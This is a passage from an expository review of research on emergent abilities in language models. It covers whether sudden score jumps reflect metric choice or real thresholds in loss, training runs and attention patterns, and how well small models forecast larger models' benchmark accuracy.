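Schaeffer and colleagues argue persuasively that BLEU and ROUGE can turn a small change into a sharp one, even though they give partial credit. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that match the reference. If no run of four matches, the score is zero, even for a perfect three-word answer. In simulations, one version of ROUGE dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

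That reply doesn't cover the loss itself, which Wei and colleagues also measured as LaMDA's cross-entropy on the correct answers of six tasks. As expected under the metric explanation, cross-entropy improved among models of up to about 27 billion parameters, even though their scores were still near chance. But on the three tasks with written answers, the cross-entropy curve bent at the same model size where scores began to rise sharply. Wei describes the bend as large and hard to predict for one of these tasks, which involves converting between phonetic symbols and ordinary spelling. No scoring rule can produce this bend, because the metric explanation depends on the loss itself being smooth. The evidence comes from a handful of model sizes, so the bend may be less sharp than it looks, but exact-match scoring doesn't fully explain the sudden improvement on this task.

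### Producing jumps in vision models

Researchers had not reported sudden abilities in image models, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create some by changing only the metric. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, it stayed near zero before rising steeply.

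Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) explains this kind of threshold with the example of an athlete in training. The height she can jump increases steadily, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle goes from almost zero to near certainty in a short time.

Two further experiments used the logic of p^k. Networks that classified handwritten digits improved gradually when the researchers scored each image separately, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when a network had to classify a whole group of images correctly to earn a point. The same thing happened with transformers that classified handwritten characters from many alphabets.

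These experiments show that a metric can make a network's gradual improvement look sudden. They can't show that the jumps in language models arose this way. The researchers chose the cut-offs and group sizes to produce the effect, whereas exact match is often the natural way to grade an arithmetic problem.

### When only the whole answer counts

Wei gives the example of someone who asks for 15 plus 23 and wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't help that person. If exact match measures what people want, then a jump in exact match means the model has suddenly become more useful, whatever caused the jump.

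The choice of metric matters more for longer tasks. Suppose a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. With a 90% success rate per step, a model finishes about one job in 200. At 98% it finishes 36% of them, and at 99.5% it finishes 78%. The success rate per step has risen by less than ten percentage points, but an employer would see a useless system become a useful one. The calculation underestimates models that notice and repair their own mistakes, but the pattern holds for any task with many steps that all have to be right.

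In principle, someone who knew the success rate per step could have predicted the rise. Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it predicted the abrupt one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. PassUntil, a later method, was one attempt to provide such evidence. Another obstacle, according to Windows on Theory, is that nobody may know how to divide a difficult task into simpler steps until someone has solved it. Arithmetic is unusually easy to divide because its answers already consist of separate digits.

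Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made the related objection in Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable. This objection doesn't undermine the metric explanation for past jumps.

### Multiple choice and the wrong options

The p^k argument doesn't apply to a benchmark like MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. There the sharpness comes from comparing options, and the 2024 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues on forecasting benchmark scores examines that comparison in detail. It follows each question through a chain of calculations:

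1. The model gives the correct option a log-probability, which is the negative of the loss on that option.
2. Taking the exponential gives the option's probability among everything the model could have written.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share.
4. The question counts as right if no other option has a larger share.

An invented question with four options shows what can go wrong. The table gives the probabilities for three models of increasing size.

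| Model | Correct option | Wrong options | Log-probability of correct option | Share | Brier score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% | −4.6 | 40% | 0.48 | Right |
| Medium | 2% | 2.5%, 0.3%, 0.2% | −3.9 | 40% | 0.62 | Wrong |
| Large | 4% | 3%, 2%, 1% | −3.2 | 40% | 0.50 | Right |

The log-probability of the correct option improves steadily from model to model. Its share of the probability given to all the options stays the same, while the result goes from right to wrong and back. A share above 50% always means a right answer, and with four options a share below 25% always means a wrong one. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong options. With more than two options, the Brier score adds up the squared errors of all the shares, and lower is better.

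Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely each question's score correlated with training compute at every step. The second step did not change rank correlations, because taking an exponential never changes the order of the models. The third step caused most of the drop in correlation, including the steep fall on ARC Challenge described earlier. Converting shares to Brier scores had little or no further effect, but converting them to right or wrong weakened the correlation again.

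The full order, from log-probability at the top to accuracy at the bottom, held in 82% to 90% of cases across benchmarks and model families, depending on the type of correlation. These comparisons used average correlations and similar summaries.

A higher probability on the correct option may not raise accuracy, because the probabilities of the wrong options also tend to rise with compute. If a question's four options are all cities, a model that learns to expect a city will give all four a higher probability before it knows which is correct. On MMLU, a model that merely learns to reply with a letter might go from 5% on each of the four letters to 24% on each. The log-probability of the correct letter then rises by 1.6 nats, but accuracy stays at 25%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options generally rise together, but among questions with the same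 probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

Wei and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks, the average losses on the right and wrong answers fell together as the models grew. At a certain size the two separated, and accuracy rose.

This complicates the advice to replace an abrupt metric with a continuous one. The log-probability of the correct answer is continuous and follows compute well, but part of its improvement may have nothing to do with knowing the answer. The correct option's share of the probability given to all the options is also continuous and is closer to what the benchmark tests, but it follows compute much less closely. The 2023 paper associated continuous metrics with smooth and predictable progress. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues reported that the Brier score,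 which is continuous, did not restore the predictability lost when the wrong options enter the calculation.

They also argue that these fluctuations don't simply average out over a benchmark. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option, so errors in one direction needn't cancel errors in the other. Knowing the average probability of the wrong options across all questions isn't enough either, because the result on each question depends on the probability of its most likely wrong option.

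The claim is more convincing as a warning about single questions than about whole benchmarks, because the correlations are all for one question at a time. An average over thousands of questions can be much steadier, as the good fits across open models suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues propose forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether that is feasible and how much it would help.

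### A jump in the score and a jump in the model

The arithmetic and vision experiments show that a sudden jump in a score doesn't prove that the model itself improved suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that the experiments don't rule out sudden improvements. They conclude that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages.

Schaeffer was less cautious in public. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes him as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric" and that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The paper doesn't support the second claim, because it rescored tasks on which researchers already knew that large models succeed. Predicting a new ability would require choosing the right smooth measure beforehand and knowing what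 value of it corresponds to success.

A steadily rising p also can't explain every score curve, because p^k rises whenever p does. Wei points to tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply, such as Hindsight Neglect, where GPT-4 reversed the decline. With exact match, p would have to fall and recover too. With multiple choice, a strong wrong option could cause this pattern, but the trend in the model's relative probabilities for the options would still have reversed.

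In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that using a continuous metric doesn't change whether a model has acquired an ability. This is right, but Schaeffer and colleagues never denied it. They dispute Wei and colleagues' claim that abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably.

To test whether the metric is responsible for a sudden jump, *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes scoring the same models with both the original metric and a continuous one, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. If the jump remains in the continuous measure, scoring thresholds can't be the cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends other checks, including separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts and removing the worked examples from them. *Understanding AI from the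 Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the metric explains some reported cases but not all. It cites Du and colleagues, Wu and Lo, and others, who report sharp transitions in continuous measures or inside networks.

Even a jump in a continuous measure can have a gradual cause. Windows on Theory describes an experiment by Barak and colleagues in which networks learned to tell whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd or even, a task called parity. The error and the loss both dropped abruptly during training, but the weights on the relevant inputs grew much more gradually.

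## Whether thresholds remain when the metric is continuous

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rescored MMLU with continuous measures in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* and still found a threshold. Other researchers have looked for jumps in single training runs, and some have traced them to changes inside the network.

### More than 30 models trained on one corpus

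Du and colleagues tested whether loss alone determines benchmark scores. They trained all their models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and a Llama-like architecture, and varied only the model size and the amount of training. They measured loss on the training text, but 93.4% of the documents appeared only once during training, so the result should be close to a validation loss.

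They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models to completion on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. These separate runs matter because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run, before the learning rate has come down, isn't equivalent to a finished model trained on the same number of tokens.

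The 12 test datasets covered six kinds of task in both languages, from factual questions to mathematics word problems. Checkpoints with equal loss scored about the same regardless of model size, and the finished smaller models fell on the same curves. When Du and colleagues plotted scores against compute instead, the three large models followed separate curves on most tasks. These results support the descriptive claim of the scaling-law account well when the corpus is fixed.

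On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese version of GSM8K, all three large models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and then gradually improved. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

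The four datasets that share a threshold aren't independent. The Chinese GSM8K is a translation of the English one, and MMLU and C-Eval are both collections of exam questions, so the surprising part is that exam questions and word problems share a threshold.

The evidence for the threshold also comes from a single corpus. Du and colleagues checked two public model families, LLaMA and Pythia, on six easier tasks each. Models with equal loss again scored similarly, except for the largest LLaMA model early in its training. But the largest Pythia model never scores above chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints, so they could not use either family to test whether the threshold appears with other corpora.

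### Scoring MMLU without right and wrong

To test the metric explanation, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the average probability the model gave the correct option, which can reveal knowledge that accuracy misses. Suppose a model is so biased towards the letter A that it always answers A, but on every question it gives the correct letter 1.5 times the odds that the bias alone would produce. If the bias alone would give A 55% and the other letters 15% each, the model's accuracy is 25%, but its average probability on the correct letter is 32%. With the bias alone, both figures would be 25%, however strong the bias.

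The other measure was the Brier score, on which lower is better. The correct letters in MMLU are evenly distributed. If a model ignores the question and always gives the letters the probabilities q₁ to q₄, its expected score is

Brier score = 1/2 + q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + q₄²

On four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, a model that always puts all its probability on the same letter gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each letter 25% scores 0.75, the lowest value possible without using the question. The score can therefore fall from 1.5 to 0.75 just because the model has stopped favouring one letter.

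Both measures supported the threshold. The probability of the correct option stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The Brier score started falling earlier, but it didn't drop below 0.75 until the loss passed the same point.

Du and colleagues use the same reasoning against the 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which jumps in LaMDA's scores disappeared under the Brier score. If the published scores were averages over the options, guessing would score 0.25 with two options, 0.19 with four and 0.16 with five. By that standard, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, so the smooth improvement among the smaller models may not have been progress on the tasks.

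The Brier score is still weaker evidence than the probability of the correct option, which stayed flat and then rose. A Brier curve can pass smoothly through 0.75, so crossing that value doesn't by itself show a threshold. A score above 0.75 doesn't prove ignorance either, because an overconfident model that puts all its probability on one option and is right 40% of the time scores 1.2.

Two good points support the metric explanation. Du and colleagues did not rescore GSM8K, so exact match could have produced that threshold. GSM8K scores may also have started rising before loss fell to 2.2. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.80 for MMLU but −0.98 for GSM8K, and the GSM8K correlation should have been weaker if its scores had been as flat as MMLU's at losses above 2.2.

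The other reply is that the flat stretch may come from the answer format, since both continuous measures depend on the letters of the options. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model beat chance on MMLU only when scored on the text of the answers. A model may therefore have some knowledge before it can express it as a letter. However, RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, showed no flat stretch. Du and colleagues think MMLU is simply harder, since RACE supplies a passage to answer from.

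### A kink or a steep bend

Du and colleagues describe performance on an emergent task, rescaled so that guessing scores 0, with a formula in two pieces:

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here η is the loss threshold and f is a function that rises as the loss L falls. They combine it with a power law for loss at a fixed number of training tokens, L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and L∞ is the value L approaches as N grows. A model then needs at least N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters to beat chance, so the threshold in loss implies a threshold in size, as in Wei and colleagues' plots.

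A sigmoid has no such threshold, because it is always slightly above its floor. Whether real scores have a kink depends on how they behave near η. On an invented four-option benchmark, accuracy stays at 25% until loss falls to 2.2, then rises by one percentage point for each further drop of 0.01 nats. The table compares this kinked curve with a sigmoid that matches it at losses of 2.0 and 1.9, and with a curve that has a sharp but smooth bend instead of the kink.

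| Loss | Kink | Sharp bend | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 27.3% |
| 2.3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.2% |
| 2.2 | 25.0% | 26.4% | 32.3% |
| 2.1 | 35.0% | 35.0% | 37.4% |
| 2.0 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 1.9 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

Du and colleagues tested 14,042 MMLU questions, so the standard error near chance is about 0.4 points. A few checkpoints with losses around 2.3 would be enough to rule out this sigmoid. The sharp bend is much harder to rule out because it differs from the kink by at most 1.4 points, and only at losses within a few hundredths of a nat of 2.2. Ruling it out would take many checkpoints in that range, preferably from several training runs.

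Even then, a sharper bend would remain possible, because data can limit how wide the bend is but can't prove that it has no width. Du and colleagues show plots and correlations but do not fit the competing shapes, so their flat stretch is stronger evidence against a gently sloping sigmoid than for a true kink.

A kink could also come from the choice of questions, and MMLU may lack easy ones. If each question has its own loss threshold and none is above 2.2, average accuracy stays at chance until loss falls to 2.2 and then rises.

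Du and colleagues found that improvement started suddenly when loss fell below 2.2, but scores then climbed gradually, with no sudden jump in ability. They did not look inside the models for a cause.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" states that its loss threshold of 2.2 has no meaning on another corpus. A corpus with more code, which is easier to predict, would probably give the same model a lower loss. The paper suggests comparing models on a public validation text, with a correction for vocabulary size. Until someone does this for models from many developers, it will remain unknown whether open models share a threshold.

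### Training runs that succeed or fail by chance

Researchers usually train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers hundreds of times with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights, among other things.

In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one of runs that handled the longer sums well and one of runs that mostly failed. Larger networks succeeded more often.

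This can produce both a smooth trend and a jump. Suppose, for example, that a run scores 90% if it learns the task and 2% if it doesn't.

| Model size | Share of runs that learn | Average score | Most common score | Example with one run per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 60% | 55% | 90% | 2% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

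The average rises steadily, but no single run scores close to 55%. Someone who trains one model of each size has about a 65% chance of seeing a single clean jump, and the size at which it occurs is random. About a third of the time, the score drops back at some larger size.

The real networks behaved similarly. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs changed gradually except between two and three layers, where a cluster of successful runs appeared at once. Single-layer networks never succeeded at any width, although they were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the task requires a minimum network size, but that this minimum is well below the size at which most runs succeed.

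To check whether exact match had created the clusters, they took the highest loss on any token of each answer and averaged these values over the test. The clusters remained under this metric, which is a continuous counterpart of exact match because a single wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong.

The researchers also tried to reproduce the effect in real language models. They erased the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, then trained them further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random restarts per mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the smaller model's runs split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more, while all runs of the larger model scored around 25% or above. Across runs, the loss on MMLU also formed clusters, but the ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak.

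These results are limited evidence about MMLU knowledge. The runs near 0% failed to produce a valid letter, so the split mainly reflected differences in answer format. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the models rose from 25%, which is a different change. Erasing and relearning two layers is also only a rough substitute for pretraining from scratch.

A third experiment, on English grammar, avoids the format problem. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule, moving the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong one, moving the first auxiliary verb. They were then tested on sentences where the two rules give different answers. When 90% of the other training sentences favoured the correct rule, most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%, so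 the larger networks applied one rule more consistently, whether it was right or wrong.

These experiments weaken the explanatory claim for individual models. The networks differ in which rule they have learned, rather than in how far they have moved along a smooth curve. The clusters also mean ordinary loss can't fully determine a score on such tasks. Defenders of predictability can answer that the odds of success change smoothly, so a forecast of the average over many runs may still work. However, few developers could afford to train a large model that many times.

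Chance may matter less in ordinary pretraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who compared repeated pretraining runs and found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially.

### Attention patterns behind the jumps

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates what changes inside a model when an ability appears. The experiments used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and checkpoints every 1,000 steps for most of training. The tasks were simple, such as repeating a string, continuing a numbered list, or working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

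For each task, the probability of the correct next token on one example stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing of the rise differed between seeds, and in some small models it never happened. Larger models learned earlier on average, and every model with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to repeat the string.

The researchers suspected the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that decide which earlier tokens to draw on. They tested this by patching:

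1. Run the example through the first checkpoint that solves the task, and record where each head attends.
2. Run it through the checkpoint just before, but force one head to use the recorded pattern.
3. Repeat this for every head, and keep the 16 that most raise the probability of the correct token.
4. Force all 16 patterns into the earlier checkpoint together.

This recovered most of the missing performance. For string repetition, the heads included one that had learned to attend to the previous token and another that found the token to copy. The earlier checkpoint could apparently already do much of the rest of the task, but it attended to the wrong positions.

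The researchers then built artificial tasks in which they knew which positions the network should attend to. In one, a network had to predict 16 binary digits, each of which depended on three digits of an earlier row. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped, as the network learned one output digit at a time. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right positions, the flat stretches disappeared and the network learned almost at once. Without this help, some networks given longer inputs made no progress in 10,000 steps.

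This is harder to explain by the choice of metric, because the drops occurred in the loss itself. The choice of metric could more easily explain the Pythia results, because probability is a steep function of loss. If the loss on a token falls from 9 nats to 5, its probability stays below 1%, and a plot of probability will look flat. A plot of log-probability might show earlier progress. The timing also varied between examples of the same task, so a benchmark average could still rise gradually. Baherwani and colleagues note that they tested only elementary abilities in models with under 1 billion parameters.

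A sudden change in behaviour can also have gradual parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues (2024) in which many heads slowly became better at continuing earlier patterns, and their contributions added up to a sharp change in the whole network. A defender of the explanatory claim could argue that the Pythia jumps also have gradual parts, since the patching experiment compares checkpoints about 2 billion tokens apart and doesn't show how the patterns formed in between.

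Theory suggests that whether thresholds remain depends on the architecture. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer network that learns to copy the previous token. With softmax attention, which standard transformers use, the network has two possible solutions, one that spreads attention widely and one that concentrates it on the right token. As the training data grows, the concentrated pattern replaces the spread-out one as the best solution, and the loss drops abruptly, at about 300 examples in the paper's main case. With linear attention, a simpler variant, the copying pattern develops gradually.

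The task and the measure were the same for both, so scoring can't explain the difference. The mathematics applies to an idealised network in the limit of large size, but the transition also appeared in training with a standard optimizer.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked continuous statistics of language during training, including word length and vocabulary, instead of benchmark scores. Several of these statistics changed abruptly at the same time, so the changes are less likely to be an artefact of one measure. However, the statistics don't show whether a model gained a useful ability.

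### Many small jumps and a smooth loss

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* explains how overall loss could fall smoothly even if abilities arrive suddenly, because the small drops in loss from learning discrete skills can add up to a power law. In its general form, the k-th skill helps with a share of text proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and a language model that has learned the first n skills has a reducible loss roughly proportional to n^(−α).

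If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model learns grows in proportion to its size, and the loss falls as a power law in size with exponent α. If a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, the exponent for training data is α/(α+1), because it takes much more text to supply enough examples of rare skills.

Michaud and colleagues, who proposed the model, tested it with 500 invented subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to compute the parity of three particular binary digits. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the total loss fell smoothly.

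Michaud and colleagues found a less clear pattern in real text when they measured the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens. On a few tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The quantization model can explain this if most tokens depend on many skills. That makes the model hard to refute, since enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues say universal discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, and concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

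Their attempt to find the skills gave mixed support to their theory. They grouped tokens according to which weights the language model would change to predict them better, and many groups made sense, such as tokens that continue a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, while Pythia's scaling law implies −1.08. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. That paper's "Domino" model also assumes discrete skills but fits published exponents for training steps better.

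Michaud and colleagues did not repeat their training runs, and they warned that an apparent jump on a single token could be noise. Baherwani and colleagues' repeated runs partly address this concern, because the ability to continue a numbered list, one of the skills in the Pythia groups, appeared abruptly in individual runs.

The model could also explain why Du and colleagues saw two kinds of task. A benchmark that draws on skills of widely different frequency should improve steadily, while one that depends on a few skills of similar frequency should stay flat and then rise. A smooth loss therefore neither confirms nor rules out the explanatory claim.

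### Skills in a similar order

If models learn the most useful skills first, different models should learn them in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using 91 small tasks and four groups of open models (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as changing "run" to "running", and 38 combined simple steps, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING".

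The researchers recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy threshold on each task, then compared the order in which tasks passed it for 45 pairs of models. With the threshold at 80%, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to text, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and finally harder reasoning. A combined task passed the threshold no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 comparisons, and before both parts in three.

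This consistent order is compatible with chance affecting when a skill appears, because the tasks range from copying a word to multistep arithmetic. Chance can make a model learn each task somewhat earlier or later without moving arithmetic ahead of copying. Part of the agreement may also come from tasks that models never learned, which Liu, Sun and colleagues placed together at the end of the order.

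The correlations fell substantially when the moment of learning was defined as reaching a percentage of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy. The suggested explanation is that a weak model can reach, say, half of its own best score without being able to do the task in any useful sense.

The study supports a shared order of learning more than it supports sudden learning. It focused on the order, not on how sharp each rise was. It scored every task by exact match and used checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart. Even if every skill improved gradually, easy tasks would still pass 80% before hard ones, so the whole result is compatible with the metric explanation.

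## How well small models predict the accuracy of larger ones

Even if some abilities begin abruptly, forecasts may work once small models have started to improve, because their scores then contain some information about the rest of the rise. Developers want such forecasts so they can compare data and settings cheaply before an expensive training run. Since 2024, several groups have fitted curves to small models' results, extended them to larger models and checked the predictions. Some predictions of average scores were almost exactly right, but some forecasts for single benchmarks were far off.

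### Forecasts through the loss

Meta forecast the ARC Challenge accuracy of Llama 3, its 2024 model family, in two steps. The first related training compute to the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, adjusted for answer length. The second converted that loss into accuracy with a sigmoid. Bhagia and colleagues, who later adopted the same design, point out that Meta predicted only one benchmark. Meta also had to train many small models first to find the best split of compute between model size and data.

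Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted an average over 17 tasks instead. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web datasets. Many developers train small models on far more data than is optimal for the compute, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Gadre and colleagues therefore made the loss depend on both the compute C and the number of training tokens per parameter, M:

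L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

This follows from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula if its two exponents are equal. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so N = √(C/(6M)) and D = √(CM/6). Substituting these gives the new formula, with η equal to half the old exponent. Changing M moves the curve up or down but does not change the exponent.

The second step is an exponential:

average error = ε − k·exp(−γL)

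Here the error is the share of wrong answers, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Accuracy is then a floor of 1 − ε plus an exponential, which is also the approximate shape of a sigmoid at losses well above its midpoint. The exponential keeps rising as the loss falls, but the loss can't fall below E, which limits the predicted accuracy. With ε = k = 1 and γ equal to the length of the answer, the formula becomes the exact-match rule from the metric explanation.

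Gadre and colleagues fitted this curve to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. They then predicted the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that used about 20 times as much compute as the six together. The table shows how far each prediction was from the actual error rate, as a percentage of that rate. The LAMBADA task is to predict the last word of a passage, and OpenBookQA tests elementary science.

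| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The predicted averages are very accurate, but the 0.05% error was probably partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues removed the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the fit, the error on the RedPajama average rose to 10.6%. The five remaining models predicted the large model's loss to within 0.7%, with less than a tenth of the compute, so most of the difficulty was in predicting accuracy from loss.

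The choice of tasks also made the forecast easier. Gadre and colleagues started from 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 percentage points. This rule excluded MMLU and any other task on which the small models scored near chance.

*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) fits the same exponential to the average error on six benchmarks, both for models that read tokens and for models that read single bytes. The fits are smooth, but the constants differ between the two designs. At a loss of 0.95 bits per byte, the formulas for ordinary training give an average error of 53% for the token model and 60% for the byte model, so a forecast for one design that used the other's constants would be off by seven percentage points.

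### A ladder of small models

Bhagia and colleagues wanted to forecast accuracy on individual benchmarks with less compute. Their targets were two OLMo 2 models at the end of the first stage of pretraining, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The 16 small runs, which they call a ladder, used less than 1% of the two targets' combined compute.

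This was a long extrapolation. The larger target used about 200 times the compute of the largest of the small runs. It was also trained on about 380 tokens per parameter, while none of the small runs used more than 200.

The first step used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to predict each benchmark's task loss from model size and the amount of training data. The second step used a sigmoid to predict accuracy from that loss. The forecasts for both target models came within two points of the actual accuracy on four of eight multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, a test about everyday social situations. Across all eight, the forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger.

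Bhagia and colleagues also tested each step separately. The table shows the prediction errors for the 7-billion-parameter model as percentages of the actual values. It includes BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and WinoGrande (working out what a word such as "it" refers to), which they had left out of the main eight benchmarks because the scores were noisy.

| Benchmark | Predicted loss | Accuracy from the true loss | Accuracy from the predicted loss |
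|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| WinoGrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| ARC Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

Using the predicted loss instead of the true one made the accuracy forecast worse on six benchmarks and better on four. On ARC Challenge, the predicted loss was too high and the sigmoid was also off, and the two errors added up. On BoolQ and WinoGrande, the two errors partly cancelled. An accurate final forecast can therefore come from two inaccurate steps, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel for the next model.

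Gadre and colleagues missed HellaSwag's error rate by 26% to 82%, while the ladder came within two points of its accuracy. Among the ten benchmarks, HellaSwag's loss varied least between the last checkpoints of the ladder's largest model, so the difference more likely comes from the method than from noise. The ladder may have done better because it used a sigmoid and the task loss, or because it fit many more data points.

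Bhagia and colleagues suggest using this variation between checkpoints as an advance warning. Across the ten benchmarks, the variation in task loss correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step. That figure depends heavily on WinoGrande, which had the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Among the other nine benchmarks, the correlation is only about 0.33. Test size also limits how accurate forecasts can be. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which no forecasting method can remove.

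Changing the intermediate loss can also reduce the prediction error on some benchmarks. When the loss on ordinary web text from C4 replaced the task loss, the error for the smaller target model fell from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC Challenge but rose from 1.4% to 4.5% on HellaSwag. Someone who picks the better loss for each benchmark after seeing the results will overestimate how well the method works. Bhagia and colleagues generally recommend a task-specific loss, because C4 may not resemble other benchmarks.

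The same ladder of small models gave larger prediction errors for a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens. The small runs together used 0.45% of the compute needed to train that model. Less noisy benchmarks were still easier to predict.

Bhagia and colleagues predicted MMLU accuracy well when they scored models on the text of the answers. In this format, the largest of their small models already scored about 35%, well above chance. When models must reply with a letter, as in the tests that Wei and colleagues discussed, the ability appears only at several billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues found accuracy in that format harder to extrapolate from their small models and left it for future work, so they did not predict the rise from chance that made MMLU a standard example of emergence.

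### Eighteen predictable tasks out of 46

All these forecasts assume that a benchmark follows a regular curve in the first place. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this is true. They went back to Gadre and colleagues' results on all 46 tasks, including the 29 that had not been part of the average, and sorted the tasks by how scores changed as validation loss fell:

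- **Predictable:** scores lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation, such as taking the exponential of the loss.
- **Inverse:** scores get worse.
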